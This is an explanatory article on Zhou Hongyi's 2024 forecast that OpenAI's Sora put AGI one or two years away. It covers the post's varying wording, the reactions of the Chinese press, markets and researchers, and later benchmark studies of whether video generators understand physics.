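# Zhou Hongyi's 2024 claim that OpenAI's Sora brought AGI within one or two years

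## What Zhou Hongyi wrote and how he argued for it

In February 2024, the Chinese technology entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi wrote on Weibo, China's largest Twitter-style platform, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might now be one or two years away instead of ten. He was responding to Sora, a model from the American company OpenAI that generates video from written descriptions. AGI usually means AI with the general range of human abilities, rather than AI that does one kind of task well. People in the field disagree about what counts as AGI, so a forecast depends on the forecaster's definition.

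Zhou is the founder and chairman of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. He also sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national political advisory body. He often comments publicly on AI. In 2023, when a group of Western technologists called for a pause on models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4, Zhou answered on Weibo that China was two years behind GPT-4 anyway, as Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

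OpenAI showed Sora on 15 February 2024 (16 February in China), but the public could not use it. Most people judged it from 48 clips that OpenAI had released, each nine seconds to a minute long, according to *科技速览* (2024), a digest of press reports that 广州市科普工作联席会议办公室, a popular-science office in Guangzhou, compiled for city leaders. The clips caused a stir partly because AI videos had until then averaged about four seconds, as the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024) noted.

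OpenAI said on its website that it was teaching AI to understand and simulate the physical world in motion, so that later models could help people with problems that require real-world interaction. It called Sora a foundation for such models and described the ability to simulate the world as an important milestone on the way to AGI. This reasoning draws on the idea of a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets a system predict what will happen next or what an action will cause. Runway, a rival maker of video tools, had announced its own research on "general world models" two months earlier. OpenAI had therefore already linked video models to AGI before Zhou wrote about it, and Zhou added the estimate that AGI was one or two years away.

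### The post and its versions

Chinese newspapers printed excerpts from the Weibo post, and the Guangzhou digest has the fullest set. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, dates the post to 16 February. Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024) places Zhou's first comments on the day after Sora's release, which was 16 February in the US and 17 February in China. The post cannot be later than 17 February, because the Securities Times reported its argument that day.

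The number is less certain than the date. The heading over the Securities Times extract is "Ten years to one", and 海峡都市报 repeated this on 20 February as what Zhou had posted. The Shanghai Securities News of 19 February and Coinlive both had ten years shrinking to "one or two". *Sora's Surge* (Shan, 2024), a commentary published in Singapore, took the same figure from the Shanghai news site The Paper. The one-year version also states that AGI *will* arrive sooner, while the other states that it *may*.

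Gelonghui Finance's *OpenAI unleashed a giant killer, and Sora detonated again!* (2024), the English version of a Chinese stock-market article, gives the figure as "two or three years". This is probably a translation error, since the same text misspells Zhou's name, refers to him as "she", and has him announcing that AGI will come soon, "just a few years ago". None of the Chinese newspapers quoted above gives that figure. Only the Chinese original could confirm or rule out a translation error.

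The garbled line about "a few years ago" makes sense only as a mistranslation of something like "a matter of the next few years". *How Sora Highlights the Next Leap Toward AGI and Shifts AI Competition*, an English summary by NewBeeNLP, follows the same five points as Zhou's post without naming him and also predicts AGI within a few years. The evidence is thin, but Zhou seems to have opened with this vague timeframe and given the more specific "one or two years" elsewhere.

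The deadline for scoring the forecast depends on which wording is used. One year ended in February 2025, two years ended in February 2026, and "a few years" has no clear end. "One or two" has the best support, and the qualifier "may" belongs with it.

Zhou argued for his AGI date in two of the post's five points, which concern how Sora worked and what a machine could learn from video. The other three have no bearing on the date. In them, he wrote that technological competition depends on density of talent and accumulated expertise, that AI would stimulate people's creativity before it upended every industry, and that Chinese models trailed GPT-4 by a year and a half while OpenAI surely had secret weapons.

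### The technical premise

Zhou began with the older tools, which used diffusion. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time until an image appears. In Zhou's view, a video made this way was a stack of pictures in which the software moved graphic elements around on a flat plane, with no knowledge of the world or of physical laws.

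Zhou thought Sora was different. He wrote that it understands, as a person does, that a tank hits with enormous force, so in its videos a tank wrecks a car and never the reverse. He attributed this knowledge to the large language model, a neural network that is trained on text to predict the next word and is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. He thought these models did more than fill in blanks and had a complete grasp of the world's knowledge. OpenAI, he wrote, had trained a language model and diffusion together, and the combination could both understand the real world and simulate it.

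Zhou's tank example is weak evidence. "Never" is a strong claim to base on a few dozen clips that OpenAI had picked, and the published extract does not identify any clip in which a tank meets a car. Footage of a car crushing a tank is also rare, so a generator that merely reproduced what usually happens would get this case right without modelling force. OpenAI warned at the release that Sora might get particular cases of cause and effect wrong, such as showing a person bite into a biscuit and leave no bite mark.

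*Video generation models as world simulators*, the technical report OpenAI published with Sora, leaves out details of the model and its implementation, but the outline is clear enough to check the claim that OpenAI had joined a language model to diffusion. Chinese developers reposted the report with translations, *VGM之Sora* among them.

Language models split text into small units called tokens, so that prose in any language, computer code and mathematics all take the same form and one model can learn from all of them. OpenAI did something similar with video. It compressed each clip and cut the result into patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short moment. This gave still images and videos of different lengths and shapes the same form, so Sora could train on all of them.

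The generator is a diffusion transformer. A transformer, the type of neural network inside ChatGPT, is good at relating each unit in a sequence to the others. Sora starts with patches of pure noise, which the transformer cleans up step by step, guided by the text prompt, until they can be turned into video. Because it works on many frames at once, it is more likely to keep a character looking the same after she walks behind a lamp post.

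Language models have two other uses in Sora. OpenAI had a captioning model write detailed descriptions of the training videos, a technique it had already used for its image generator DALL·E 3. When a user types a short prompt, a GPT model expands it into a long, specific one before the video is generated. Xinmin Weekly's *Sora颠覆* (2024) and the technical summary *探索Sora背后秘密* describe both uses.

So Zhou identified the right components but misunderstood the language model's role. According to OpenAI, language models caption the training clips and expand the prompt. OpenAI does not describe a chatbot passing its knowledge of tanks to the video generator. Apart from what the captions could convey, Sora had to learn how objects move and collide from the footage.

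Xie Saining of New York University, a co-author of an important paper on diffusion transformers, gave a description similar to Zhou's. According to Xinmin Weekly, he judged that Sora was probably a diffusion transformer combined with GPT technology. OpenAI had left much of the design undisclosed, so "language model plus diffusion" was a tolerable shorthand for an outsider in the first days.

The contrast with earlier tools holds up less well. Sora was also a diffusion model, and like the others it produced a series of flat frames. It often kept a scene consistent in three dimensions as the camera moved, but OpenAI listed this among the abilities that had emerged from training, so "leaving 2D behind" describes how the videos looked more than how Sora made them. OpenAI later attributed the progress mostly to size. *Sora 2 发布* (2025), its announcement of the successor model, credited more computing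 power in training for simple behaviours such as object permanence, where things continue to exist when out of sight. It also called the 2024 version the "GPT-1 moment" of video, after the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT language models.

This correction barely weakens Zhou's argument. If Sora learned its physics from footage, with little help from a language model, then models can learn well from footage, which the next step of his argument requires.

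### From video to AGI

Zhou supposed that OpenAI had trained Sora on a great deal of video, and that future systems would learn mainly from video and from what cameras capture. He wrote that once an AI is connected to a camera and has watched every film and everything on YouTube and TikTok, it will understand the world far better than text could ever teach it, because pictures carry more information than text and video carries far more than pictures. He concluded that AGI would then not be far off.

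Zhou's argument rests on how much information video contains, which is a poor measure of how much a learner gets from it. Most of the data in a minute of film records details like the texture of walls and the movement of leaves. Text records much that can't be filmed, such as proofs, motives and laws. Zhou's narrower point is stronger. He argues that some everyday knowledge is so obvious that people seldom write it down, and that a machine might learn it by watching.

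Zhou made that point better a week later, in an interview with Global Times on 23 February. He called the videos a "by-product" and said that to make them, Sora had to learn how the many things in a real scene affect one another. Some people had objected that drawing software can also produce a dog in the snow. Zhou replied that a still dog on still snow takes no common sense, because the software only has to copy how it looks. To show a dog romping while snow falls around it, he said, a system has to have built up common sense about the real world.

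His other example was a robot in a kitchen. He said GPT had solved the first big problem, which was getting machines and people to understand each other. But a robot asked to fetch tomatoes from the fridge and fry them with eggs would run into trouble, because it has to know that eggs break when dropped and tomatoes don't. It also has to have seen someone crack an egg to know how to do it. Zhou thought OpenAI might have achieved this unintentionally while developing Sora, and he expected uses in robotics and self-driving cars.

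This is the closest Zhou came to explaining how video generation could lead to AGI. His outline is reasonable: a machine that combined GPT's language with Sora's knowledge of how objects behave could act in the world. But Sora turned descriptions into clips, while a robot has to decide how hard to grip an egg and adjust when it slips. A model that can generate a video of the egg breaking may hold some of the knowledge the robot needs, but Zhou did not explain how the robot would access it.

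His conclusion in the interview was much milder. He said that "Sora brings us a step closer to AGI" and gave no date. The article uses "one or two years" only for his estimate of how long Chinese firms would need to narrow the gap with American ones.

Zhou's argument supports little more than the claim that Sora brought AGI "a step closer." He cited the tank and the dog as evidence that Sora knew some physics, and he argued that video teaches more than text because it holds denser information. Both reasons can be disputed. The published extracts of the post give no reasons for his other claims.

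Zhou cited no survey or forecaster for the ten-year figure, so it could have been his own earlier guess or a round number for what people generally believed. Much of the post's force came from the drop from ten years to one or two, which is only as credible as the ten-year figure. A reader who had expected AGI in thirty years, or in three, had no way to tell how far Sora should move that estimate.

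Zhou's argument also assumes that understanding the physical world would lead to general intelligence. A dog understands snow quite well but doesn't have general intelligence. Zhou's conclusion follows only if physical common sense is the last thing AI lacks, or if everything else it lacks would develop from that common sense. His remark about GPT and the first hurdle suggests that he leaned towards the former, but he did not say how many hurdles there were. His case for AGI doesn't mention doing original science, running a long project or learning an unfamiliar job, all of which belong to the general range of human abilities.

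Zhou also gave no support for the figure of one or two years. Even if he was right about everything else, it would follow only that AGI was nearer than people had thought, and it could still be fifteen years away. To get to one or two years, he needed to estimate how long it would take to train a model on all those films, how much its understanding would improve as a result, and how much improvement AGI required, but he estimated none of these. OpenAI had called world simulation a milestone towards AGI without suggesting how much further there was to go.

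The extracts also contain no definition of AGI and no test for deciding whether it had arrived. Zhou offered definitions only later. Two people could have looked at the same AI system in February 2026 and disagreed about whether the forecast had come true, and they could not have settled the question from his post.

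## How the Chinese press and Chinese researchers responded

The Chinese press mostly reduced Zhou's forecast to the claim that Sora had cut the wait for AGI from ten years to one. A typical example is Chongqing Business Daily's *Sora概念股还能狂飙多久？* (2024), a 23 February spread on how long Sora-related shares could keep climbing. The newspaper asked whether AGI had really arrived, then quoted two celebrity reactions: Elon Musk's post "gg humans" ("gg" is what video-game players type to concede a match) and Zhou's ten-years-to-one claim. It left out Zhou's argument about cameras and video.

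The Guangzhou digest printed some of the argument. Its next item was about whether AGI left humanity only five years. That figure came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who expects machines to cause a catastrophe.

In the Chinese edition of Global Times, 樊, 刘 and 刘 quoted Zhou more fully in *眼见为实”或成过去,AI“文生视频”如何改变未来?*, where he is quoted as writing that AGI was not a matter of 10 or 20 years and might come within one or two. This probably explains why two figures circulated, since "ten years to one" works as a heading and "one or two" seems to be what he wrote when he explained the idea.

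### The share rally

Chinese stock markets reopened on Monday 19 February after the Spring Festival holiday. Sora-related shares rose 16.17% that day and more than 40% over the first four trading days, according to Chongqing Business Daily. *Chinese AI Stocks Jump by Limit After OpenAI Debuts Text-to-Video Model* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) listed several firms whose shares rose 20%, their daily limit. By comparison, the Shanghai Composite gained 1.56% on the first day, according to CGTN's *Chinese shares close higher on first trading day of Chinese New Year* (2024).

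Some of the companies whose shares rose had little to show. An employee of Insight Brand Marketing, whose shares had risen 20%, told Zhang and Fan that the company would start developing a text-to-video function the following month. Sinodata, a software company, announced that a deal with Microsoft would give it priority access to Sora once Microsoft's cloud service offered the model. The Shenzhen exchange asked what that meant, but TechNode's *Sinodata shares max out second day after announcing priority access to Sora* (2024) reported that the shares rose by their daily limit again the next morning. 海峡都市报 found people online charging up to 99 yuan for courses on making money with Sora, which consisted mostly of freely available material.

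The Chongqing paper traced the rally to announcements that OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had all made during the holiday, and there is no good reason to credit Zhou's post with it. Analysts in the paper had doubts about how long the rally would last. GF Securities, a brokerage, saw Sora as another large gain from scale, with no real breakthrough in its underlying principles. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute, said Sora was in one sense bad news for Chinese companies because it meant their foreign rivals were pulling further ahead.

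### Was Sora a step towards AGI?

The business writer Liu Run came closest to Zhou's argument. In *OpenAI全新发布的Sora,到底意味着什么?*, an article of 17 February, he used a cup of coffee to explain world models. Your brain remembers roughly what a full cup weighs and predicts how hard to lift. If the cup is empty, your hand jerks upward, and you remember next time that cups can be empty. Liu thought Sora was starting to learn from video in a similar way. He suggested that it could then learn from cameras too, and asked what would happen if every public camera in the world fed OpenAI. He concluded that AGI might be arriving faster, but gave no date.

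As his main example, Liu said Sora seemed to have learned that biting food leaves a mark, but OpenAI had warned that the model could get this kind of thing wrong. Liu admitted that Sora sometimes failed.

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University research group, also treated video generation as a route to AGI. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said Sora had not surprised the company, which was working on similar technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI says it is developing Sora-like technology*. He acknowledged that Zhipu was behind. Yang Jing, founder of the AI news outlet 新智元, went further in the Global Times article, saying that OpenAI had conquered language and vision and was about to make its final push for AGI.

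The same article contains the best-known caution from those first days. Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that people should not mythologise Sora. He was talking about cinema, and argued that film-makers work with heart and that a chip would struggle to replace them ("heart" and "chip" sound alike in Chinese). He expected Sora to matter for self-driving cars and simulation in the longer run. His remarks do not contradict Zhou's claim, since AGI could in principle be close even if Sora was poor at directing films.

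The 2024 journal article *从"世界模拟器"可以走向通用人工智能吗?*, by Wu Jing of Nanjing Normal University, examines whether a "world simulator" can lead to AGI. Wu found that generative models still did not fully understand the world, partly because they were weak at counterfactual reasoning. A model can reproduce many falling cups without being able to work out what would have happened if something had been different.

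Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, holds that scaling, or making models larger and training them on more data, does not produce AGI. If he is right, an impressive video model is no reason to expect AGI any sooner, let alone eight or nine years sooner.

### The Beijing panel

A panel in Beijing in March 2024 discussed these issues at more length. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates the discussion for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The speakers were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on technology policy; Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zhou Zhonghe, an evolutionary biologist, moderated.

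Zhang was the most impressed. He described a clip of a jeep that kept to the right on a rough mountain road and took the bends naturally. With traditional computer graphics, people would build 3D models of the jeep and landscape and program the rules of motion. Nobody had given Sora those rules, so it must have learned them from video.

The moderator kept objecting that this still looked like imitation. Zhang cited the physicist Richard Feynman's saying that he could not understand what he could not create, and suggested that Sora understood these scenes because it could create them. That doesn't follow, because the saying makes creation a requirement for understanding but leaves open whether something can create without understanding. Xue argued more convincingly that people also learn by taking in examples and gradually forming patterns of thought, so learning by imitation can't by itself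 rule out understanding.

Li agreed with Zhang that models were beginning to grasp common sense and physical laws, but with strong reservations. He said Sora did not yet work in three dimensions and processed pixels without accurately recognising that one thing was a car and another a road. He also thought its design was an improvement rather than a revolution. Li was judging a competitor's product, since Sora had just overtaken PixelDance, ByteDance's own video system.

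When the moderator asked how far off AGI was, only Li offered numbers. He said AGI had no strict definition, but under a specific one it might come within five years, as Jensen Huang, head of chipmaker Nvidia, had predicted. Li thought AI usually did well once people could define a task clearly and measure success. But he did not expect it to match people within ten or twenty years in their ability to understand the world, daydream and imagine.

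Zhang disputed one part of this, arguing that emotion might work as a reward signal that a machine could learn from enough data. He dismissed the idea that large models were only one piece of the puzzle, saying it must have come from a philosopher. But even he gave no date for AGI. Xue warned that the field might one day have to return to an approach it had neglected, as carmakers had returned to electric cars.

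### Other Chinese forecasts

Two prominent Chinese technology executives gave much later dates than Zhou. One was Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, who told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. According to NBC Bay Area, he defined AGI as a computer as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter, and said that the best models were far from that and nobody knew how to get there. He mentioned people who expected AGI in two years or five, but did not name Zhou.

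Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, said in December 2024 that AGI might take seven years, which points to late 2031 (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). He expected AI to become able to do more things than humans can, though perhaps not everything humans can do. He based his forecast partly on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which he called quite reliable. As he described it, reaching AGI from GPT-4 would take another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that might happen around 2030.

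The estimates differ partly because people define AGI differently. Lee's definition allows AGI to lack some human abilities, while Robin Li's requires it to be as smart as a person. Li Hang's estimate went from five years to more than twenty when he changed only the definition. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because even the shortest of these estimates is several years longer than Zhou's.

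Like Zhou's prediction, both executives' forecasts of a long wait for AGI suited their companies, though that doesn't make either forecast wrong. Lee was telling his researchers at 01.AI to avoid overly ambitious AGI experiments and build fast, cheap models. *Sora Takes Another Step Forward* (Du and Guan, 2024) reports that Robin Li had said Baidu would take an "application-driven" approach to video generation.

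### The gap with the United States

Zhou's remarks about Chinese AI touched on a sensitive subject in China. He wrote that domestic models looked close to GPT-3.5 but were a year and a half behind GPT-4, and that the gap with the United States might be growing. He called Sora a "barrel of cold water poured down China's head". Haldane quoted the phrase in the South China Morning Post and described a new crisis of confidence among Chinese AI companies and academics. Feng and Jiang, in *OpenAI’s Sora pours ‘cold water’ on China’s AI dreams*, linked the soul-searching to American sanctions, which were making it harder for China to catch up.

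Nobody had a good measure of the gap between Chinese and American AI. Fang Han, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Kunlun, thought Sora was about half a year ahead of its Chinese counterparts, according to the 广州市科普工作联席会议办公室 digest. The scholar Lu Chuanying asked Chinese and American experts about the gap at a dinner during the Munich Security Conference. All the Chinese scholars, including Lu, said it had widened since ChatGPT, while all the Americans said it had narrowed, he wrote in *客观评估中美AI发展为何如此重要*. Lu added that most of them had done no quantitative research on it. However, Liu Wei, who had also attended talks between the two countries, told Global Times that scholars on both sides generally agreed that the American lead in AI software and hardware was growing.

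A week after the post, Zhou told Global Times that China could narrow the gap within one or two years. He thought the hard part was choosing a technical direction, and that Chinese companies were quick to follow once someone else had chosen it. He compared this with the car industry, where Japanese companies had bet on hydrogen and hybrids, Tesla had bet on batteries, and the Chinese company BYD now had a chance to outsell Tesla with Tesla's approach. This statement and his post can both be true, because the gap can widen when OpenAI finds something new and shrink again as others copy it.

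Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-technology company iFlytek, told 环球时报, the Chinese edition of Global Times, that he expected his company's model to match GPT-4 within six months. But he said the release of GPT-5 could widen the gap to more than a year.

Zhou's optimism depended on Chinese teams knowing how Sora worked, much of which OpenAI had not disclosed, and having enough computing power. Du and Guan reported that two start-ups promised to match or pass Sora quickly, one of them within three to six months, but that larger companies were wary and none had enough computing power to compete with it directly. By May the expense had prompted "reality checks" at China's technology giants, according to Caixin's *China’s Dwindling AI Chip Stockpile Leaves Little Room for Sora Copycats* (2024).

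Zhou recognized the computing problem and suggested pooling the resources of all of China's AI companies. When an audience member at the Beijing panel raised a similar idea, Xue Lan said it might have worked under the planned economy of a few decades ago but would be very difficult now.

If both of Zhou's forecasts had come true, American companies could have reached AGI while Chinese companies were still catching up with the models of early 2024. According to his theory, AGI would then have been the next new direction for China to follow. He did not discuss this in the interview. By November he sounded more confident, telling 任 and 杨 (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎*, that China's large-model industry was already among the world's leaders, though it was short of chips and data.

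### Criticism of Zhou himself

Direct rebuttals of Zhou by name are hard to find. Commentators argued about Sora, film jobs and the American lead, and his prediction served as a slogan for the excitement. The closest thing to a debate was his dog-in-the-snow reply, in the Global Times interview, to people who disputed that Sora had common sense. He did not defend the one-or-two-year figure in that reply.

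Zhou plainly stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI, so it is easy to suspect him of self-interest. His company, 360, was developing its own language model. When he showed a prototype in March 2023, 360's shares rose by as much as 10% before closing 2.4% higher, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Giant 360 Jumps After Founder Showcases Its Self-Developed ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023). The shares tumbled the following month after a state newspaper warned of a bubble in chatbot stocks, according to Yuan's *Chinese leading AI companies iFlytek and 360 see their stocks tumble*.

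But the post was an odd advertisement, since Zhou praised an American company in it and said Chinese models were well behind. His February interview fits the suspicion better. In it, he predicted that 2024 would be China's "year of application" and that specialised models could beat GPT-4 in particular industries. That November, he was still recommending specialised models as China's best path. In a 2023 interview with Global Times's Chinese edition, Zhou said he seemed to have become a spokesman for GPT and a preacher of AI, which he attributed to curiosity.

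## Do video generators understand the physical world?

Zhou's forecast depended on Sora having learned how objects behave, and on later models learning far more in the same way. "Understand" is a vague word, so most experimenters test whether a system predicts the right outcome in situations it has not seen, including ones where a small change alters the result. By that standard, video generators have learned some physics, but much less than their best clips suggest.

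### The argument in 2024

OpenAI's main evidence was that Sora developed object permanence and three-dimensional consistency as the company trained it with more computing power. Futurism's *Blue Pilled* quoted a Sora research scientist as saying the model "learns about 3D geometry and consistency". OpenAI concluded that making video models larger was a promising way to build general simulators of the physical world.

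Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, called Sora a "data-driven physics engine". A physics engine calculates how things in a video game fall and collide, using equations that programmers have written. Fan thought Sora had learned something equivalent from footage, because it could not have got the pixels right otherwise. When some people objected that Sora was only manipulating pixels, Fan replied that GPT-4 only manipulates text, yet it learned to write code. Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, also took Sora as a sign that large models could model complex phenomena.

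Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* before testing it. Language models learn grammar by predicting text, so a model that predicts video might learn that things fall down. They also gave the usual objection that a model trained only on video can't intervene in the world, and so has trouble telling causes from things that merely happen together. A child intervenes, for example, by pushing a cup off a table and seeing what happens.

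Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also objected that generating a plausible video is easier than predicting what will happen in a real scene. Any prompt has a vast number of plausible videos, and a generator needs to produce only one of them. A particular real scene has far fewer correct continuations, and predicting them is harder still when they depend on someone's action. A robot needs this second kind of prediction. LeCun preferred systems such as his V-JEPA, which *A Survey* (2025) describes as learning abstract representations of video by predicting missing parts.

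OpenAI itself supplied some of the evidence against Sora. Besides the biscuit with no bite mark, it warned that Sora could confuse left and right, and it acknowledged in its technical report that the model got shattering glass wrong. Confusing left and right may only mean that Sora misread the prompt. The biscuit is stronger evidence, since a model that understood biting should show part of the biscuit missing. Still, a few examples can't settle the question, whether they are failures or successes.

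### A falling glass

Suppose someone asks a video generator for a wine glass falling off a table onto a stone floor, and the glass shatters convincingly. The generator could have produced the same clip by representing the glass as brittle and the floor as hard and deriving the break from that, or by reproducing what usually follows a falling glass in the thousands of such clips it trained on.

The prompt may also have specified the outcome shown in the video. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple, where it is unclear whether the model makes the apple fall because it understands the scene or because the prompt described the fall. If the prompt includes the word "shatters", the generator only has to depict the shattering, without predicting it.

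To test whether a video generator has learned why a dropped glass breaks, a prompt can change one condition, such as putting a thick rug on the floor or making the glass plastic, without stating the outcome. A generator that has learned the cause should show the glass surviving, while one that has learned only that dropped glasses usually break will probably show it breaking. Few people film a glass landing safely, so footage is likely to favour learning only the usual outcome.

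### Simulated collisions

An early study of this question, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), came partly from ByteDance. The researchers trained their own small models, with the same general design as Sora, on simulated videos of coloured balls, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The balls rolled at a constant speed, collided, or fell in an arc. The models received the first three frames of each video and generated the rest, and software then measured how far the balls' velocities were from the correct ones.

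Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the models were nearly perfect. The largest model in the main comparison, trained on three million videos of steady motion, had an average velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 from the measuring software alone. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced that error.

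The models' mistakes suggest that they had learned to imitate their training examples instead of learning a physical law. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls, some moving left and some right. When they gave it a slow ball rolling to the right, the model sometimes made it turn round and roll left, which no ball does by itself. They concluded that it was imitating the closest training example. In another test, the models had seen only red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, they turned it into a blue square straight after the opening frames, and they turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases.

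But the models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues tested this in a more complicated simulation with jars, bars and falling balls. When they raised the number of combinations in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%.

The paper concludes that scale alone is not enough for a model to discover physical laws, but its result on combinations is more favorable to Zhou's claim. Most everyday scenes are new arrangements of familiar objects, so a model trained on every film would seldom meet anything truly outside its range. It could be very useful in a kitchen without having learned any physical laws. The experiment is now old and used tiny models and cartoon-like scenes, so it can't show what current generators have learned.

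### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested eight video models, including Sora, on real footage. Their test, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, making 396 eight-second videos. A model gets either up to the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

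The score measures how closely generated videos match real ones in where, when and how much things move, and in their pixels. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so the researchers set the score for a second real recording at 100. Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models, at 29.5, and Sora scored lowest, at 10.0.

That ranking is unfair to Sora in two ways. VideoPoet's winning version received several frames, while Sora received only one, which couldn't show how fast things were already moving. Sora also tended to cut to another shot or move the camera despite instructions not to, which greatly lowers the score. The researchers expected its score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

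Sora's clips were the most realistic of the eight models', but it had the lowest physics score. To measure realism, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video, to pick out the generated clip from each pair of real and generated ones. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time with Sora, close to the 50% it would get by guessing, and 74.8% of the time with the next most realistic model. Across all eight models, realism and physical accuracy had no significant correlation, although eight models are too few to rule one out.

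Every frame of one Runway video looks good, but what happens in it is physically impossible. A hand lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and as the flame touches the surface, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it. Other videos got the physics right, including VideoPoet's video of paint smearing on glass, and Motamed and colleagues thought that larger and more varied training data would probably bring further improvement.

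### Signs of progress

Three of the Physics-IQ researchers also worked on the most optimistic study of the following months. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used only prompts to test Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 on tasks the models hadn't been specifically trained for. They argued that video models were becoming general tools for vision, much as language models had for text, and that Veo 3 could do simple visual reasoning such as solving mazes. Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2 was more impressive because the two were released only about half a year apart.

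A language model rewrites each prompt before Veo generates the video, and the study's researchers treated the two as one system. They acknowledged that the language model had probably found the solution in some tasks, which is a reason not to credit the video model with all of the reasoning. This is closer to Zhou's theory, in which a language model supplies the knowledge and diffusion produces the images, than anything OpenAI disclosed about the first Sora.

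When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it said the model followed physical laws more closely than earlier ones. It described earlier models as "overoptimistic" because they would bend reality to satisfy a prompt. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway, whereas in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. OpenAI also showed a backflip on a paddleboard in which the board's buoyancy and stiffness affected how it moved. It said that the model's remaining errors often looked like mistakes by the person in the video rather than breaches of physical law.

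The missed shot is a better example than Zhou's tank because the model had to go against the outcome the prompt seemed to imply. OpenAI was right that a useful simulator must be able to simulate failure. But OpenAI again chose the clips, and it admitted that Sora 2 still made many mistakes. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives a similar example from Veo 3, a basketball that bounces downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation.

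Independent tests of Sora 2 on the Physics-IQ benchmark have produced very different scores. On the original test, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, well above every model in the first study, but only 12.7 in April 2026 with the same prompts. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), an audit of the benchmark by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test clips and irrelevant movement in the reference footage for 59. Clearer prompts raised Sora 2's April score to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. The cause of the drop from 42.8 to 12.7 is unclear, but its size makes a single Physics-IQ score a poor guide to how much physics a model has learned.

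The six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested scored between 25 and 35 on the corrected benchmark with the improved prompts. Sora 2 scored 26.5, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest at 34.8. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones because the scoring formula is different, but all six models were still far from matching a second real take.

### The latest tests

Newer benchmarks are designed to test physics more directly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses 40 tasks whose outcomes can be checked with simple ratios. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing, whatever its speed. Software tracks the ball and measures both distances in pixels, so nobody needs to know the scale of the scene.

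ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did best of eight models, averaging 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 when liquid had to settle at the same level in connected containers. In free fall, where an object should fall four times as far in twice the time, they averaged only 26.61, even though every clip passed a check for visual continuity. The models seem better at producing familiar end states than at showing how fast things change, and Gao and colleagues suggest that stable arrangements may be easier.

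The hardest task involved a floating piece of ice melting with a stone inside. The water level should drop, because the stone pushes aside less water after it sinks than when the ice holds it up. No model earned any points for physics on this task. Many people would get it wrong too, so it is a demanding test of common sense.

The measurements are fairly reliable. The researchers' software gave animations with correct physics an average score of 97.53. When judging which of two generated clips was more physically correct, it agreed with human judges 52% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another only 57% of the time.

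In the same month, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, tested nine openly available models on simulated chain reactions. The overlap between generated and correct movement, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.194 for location alone and 0.043 when the timing also had to match. When the researchers removed, moved or resized objects, or changed their mass, the models responded only weakly to the changes that should have affected the outcome.

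*SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest equivalent to the falling-glass test. It contains 222 pairs of experiments in which changing one condition should reverse the outcome, and the prompts don't state the outcome. For example, an unpeeled orange floats because its peel holds air, while a peeled one sinks, but Seedance 2.5 showed both floating.

Seedance was nevertheless the best of the ten models. It showed the right outcome in 53.8% of individual videos but got both videos right in only 24.8% of pairs, compared with 1.4% of pairs for the weakest model. Choosing outcomes at random would, on average, get half the videos and a quarter of the pairs right. This comparison is slightly harsh because videos that showed neither outcome clearly counted as wrong. But when both videos in a pair had a clear outcome, every model showed the same outcome in both more than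 half the time.

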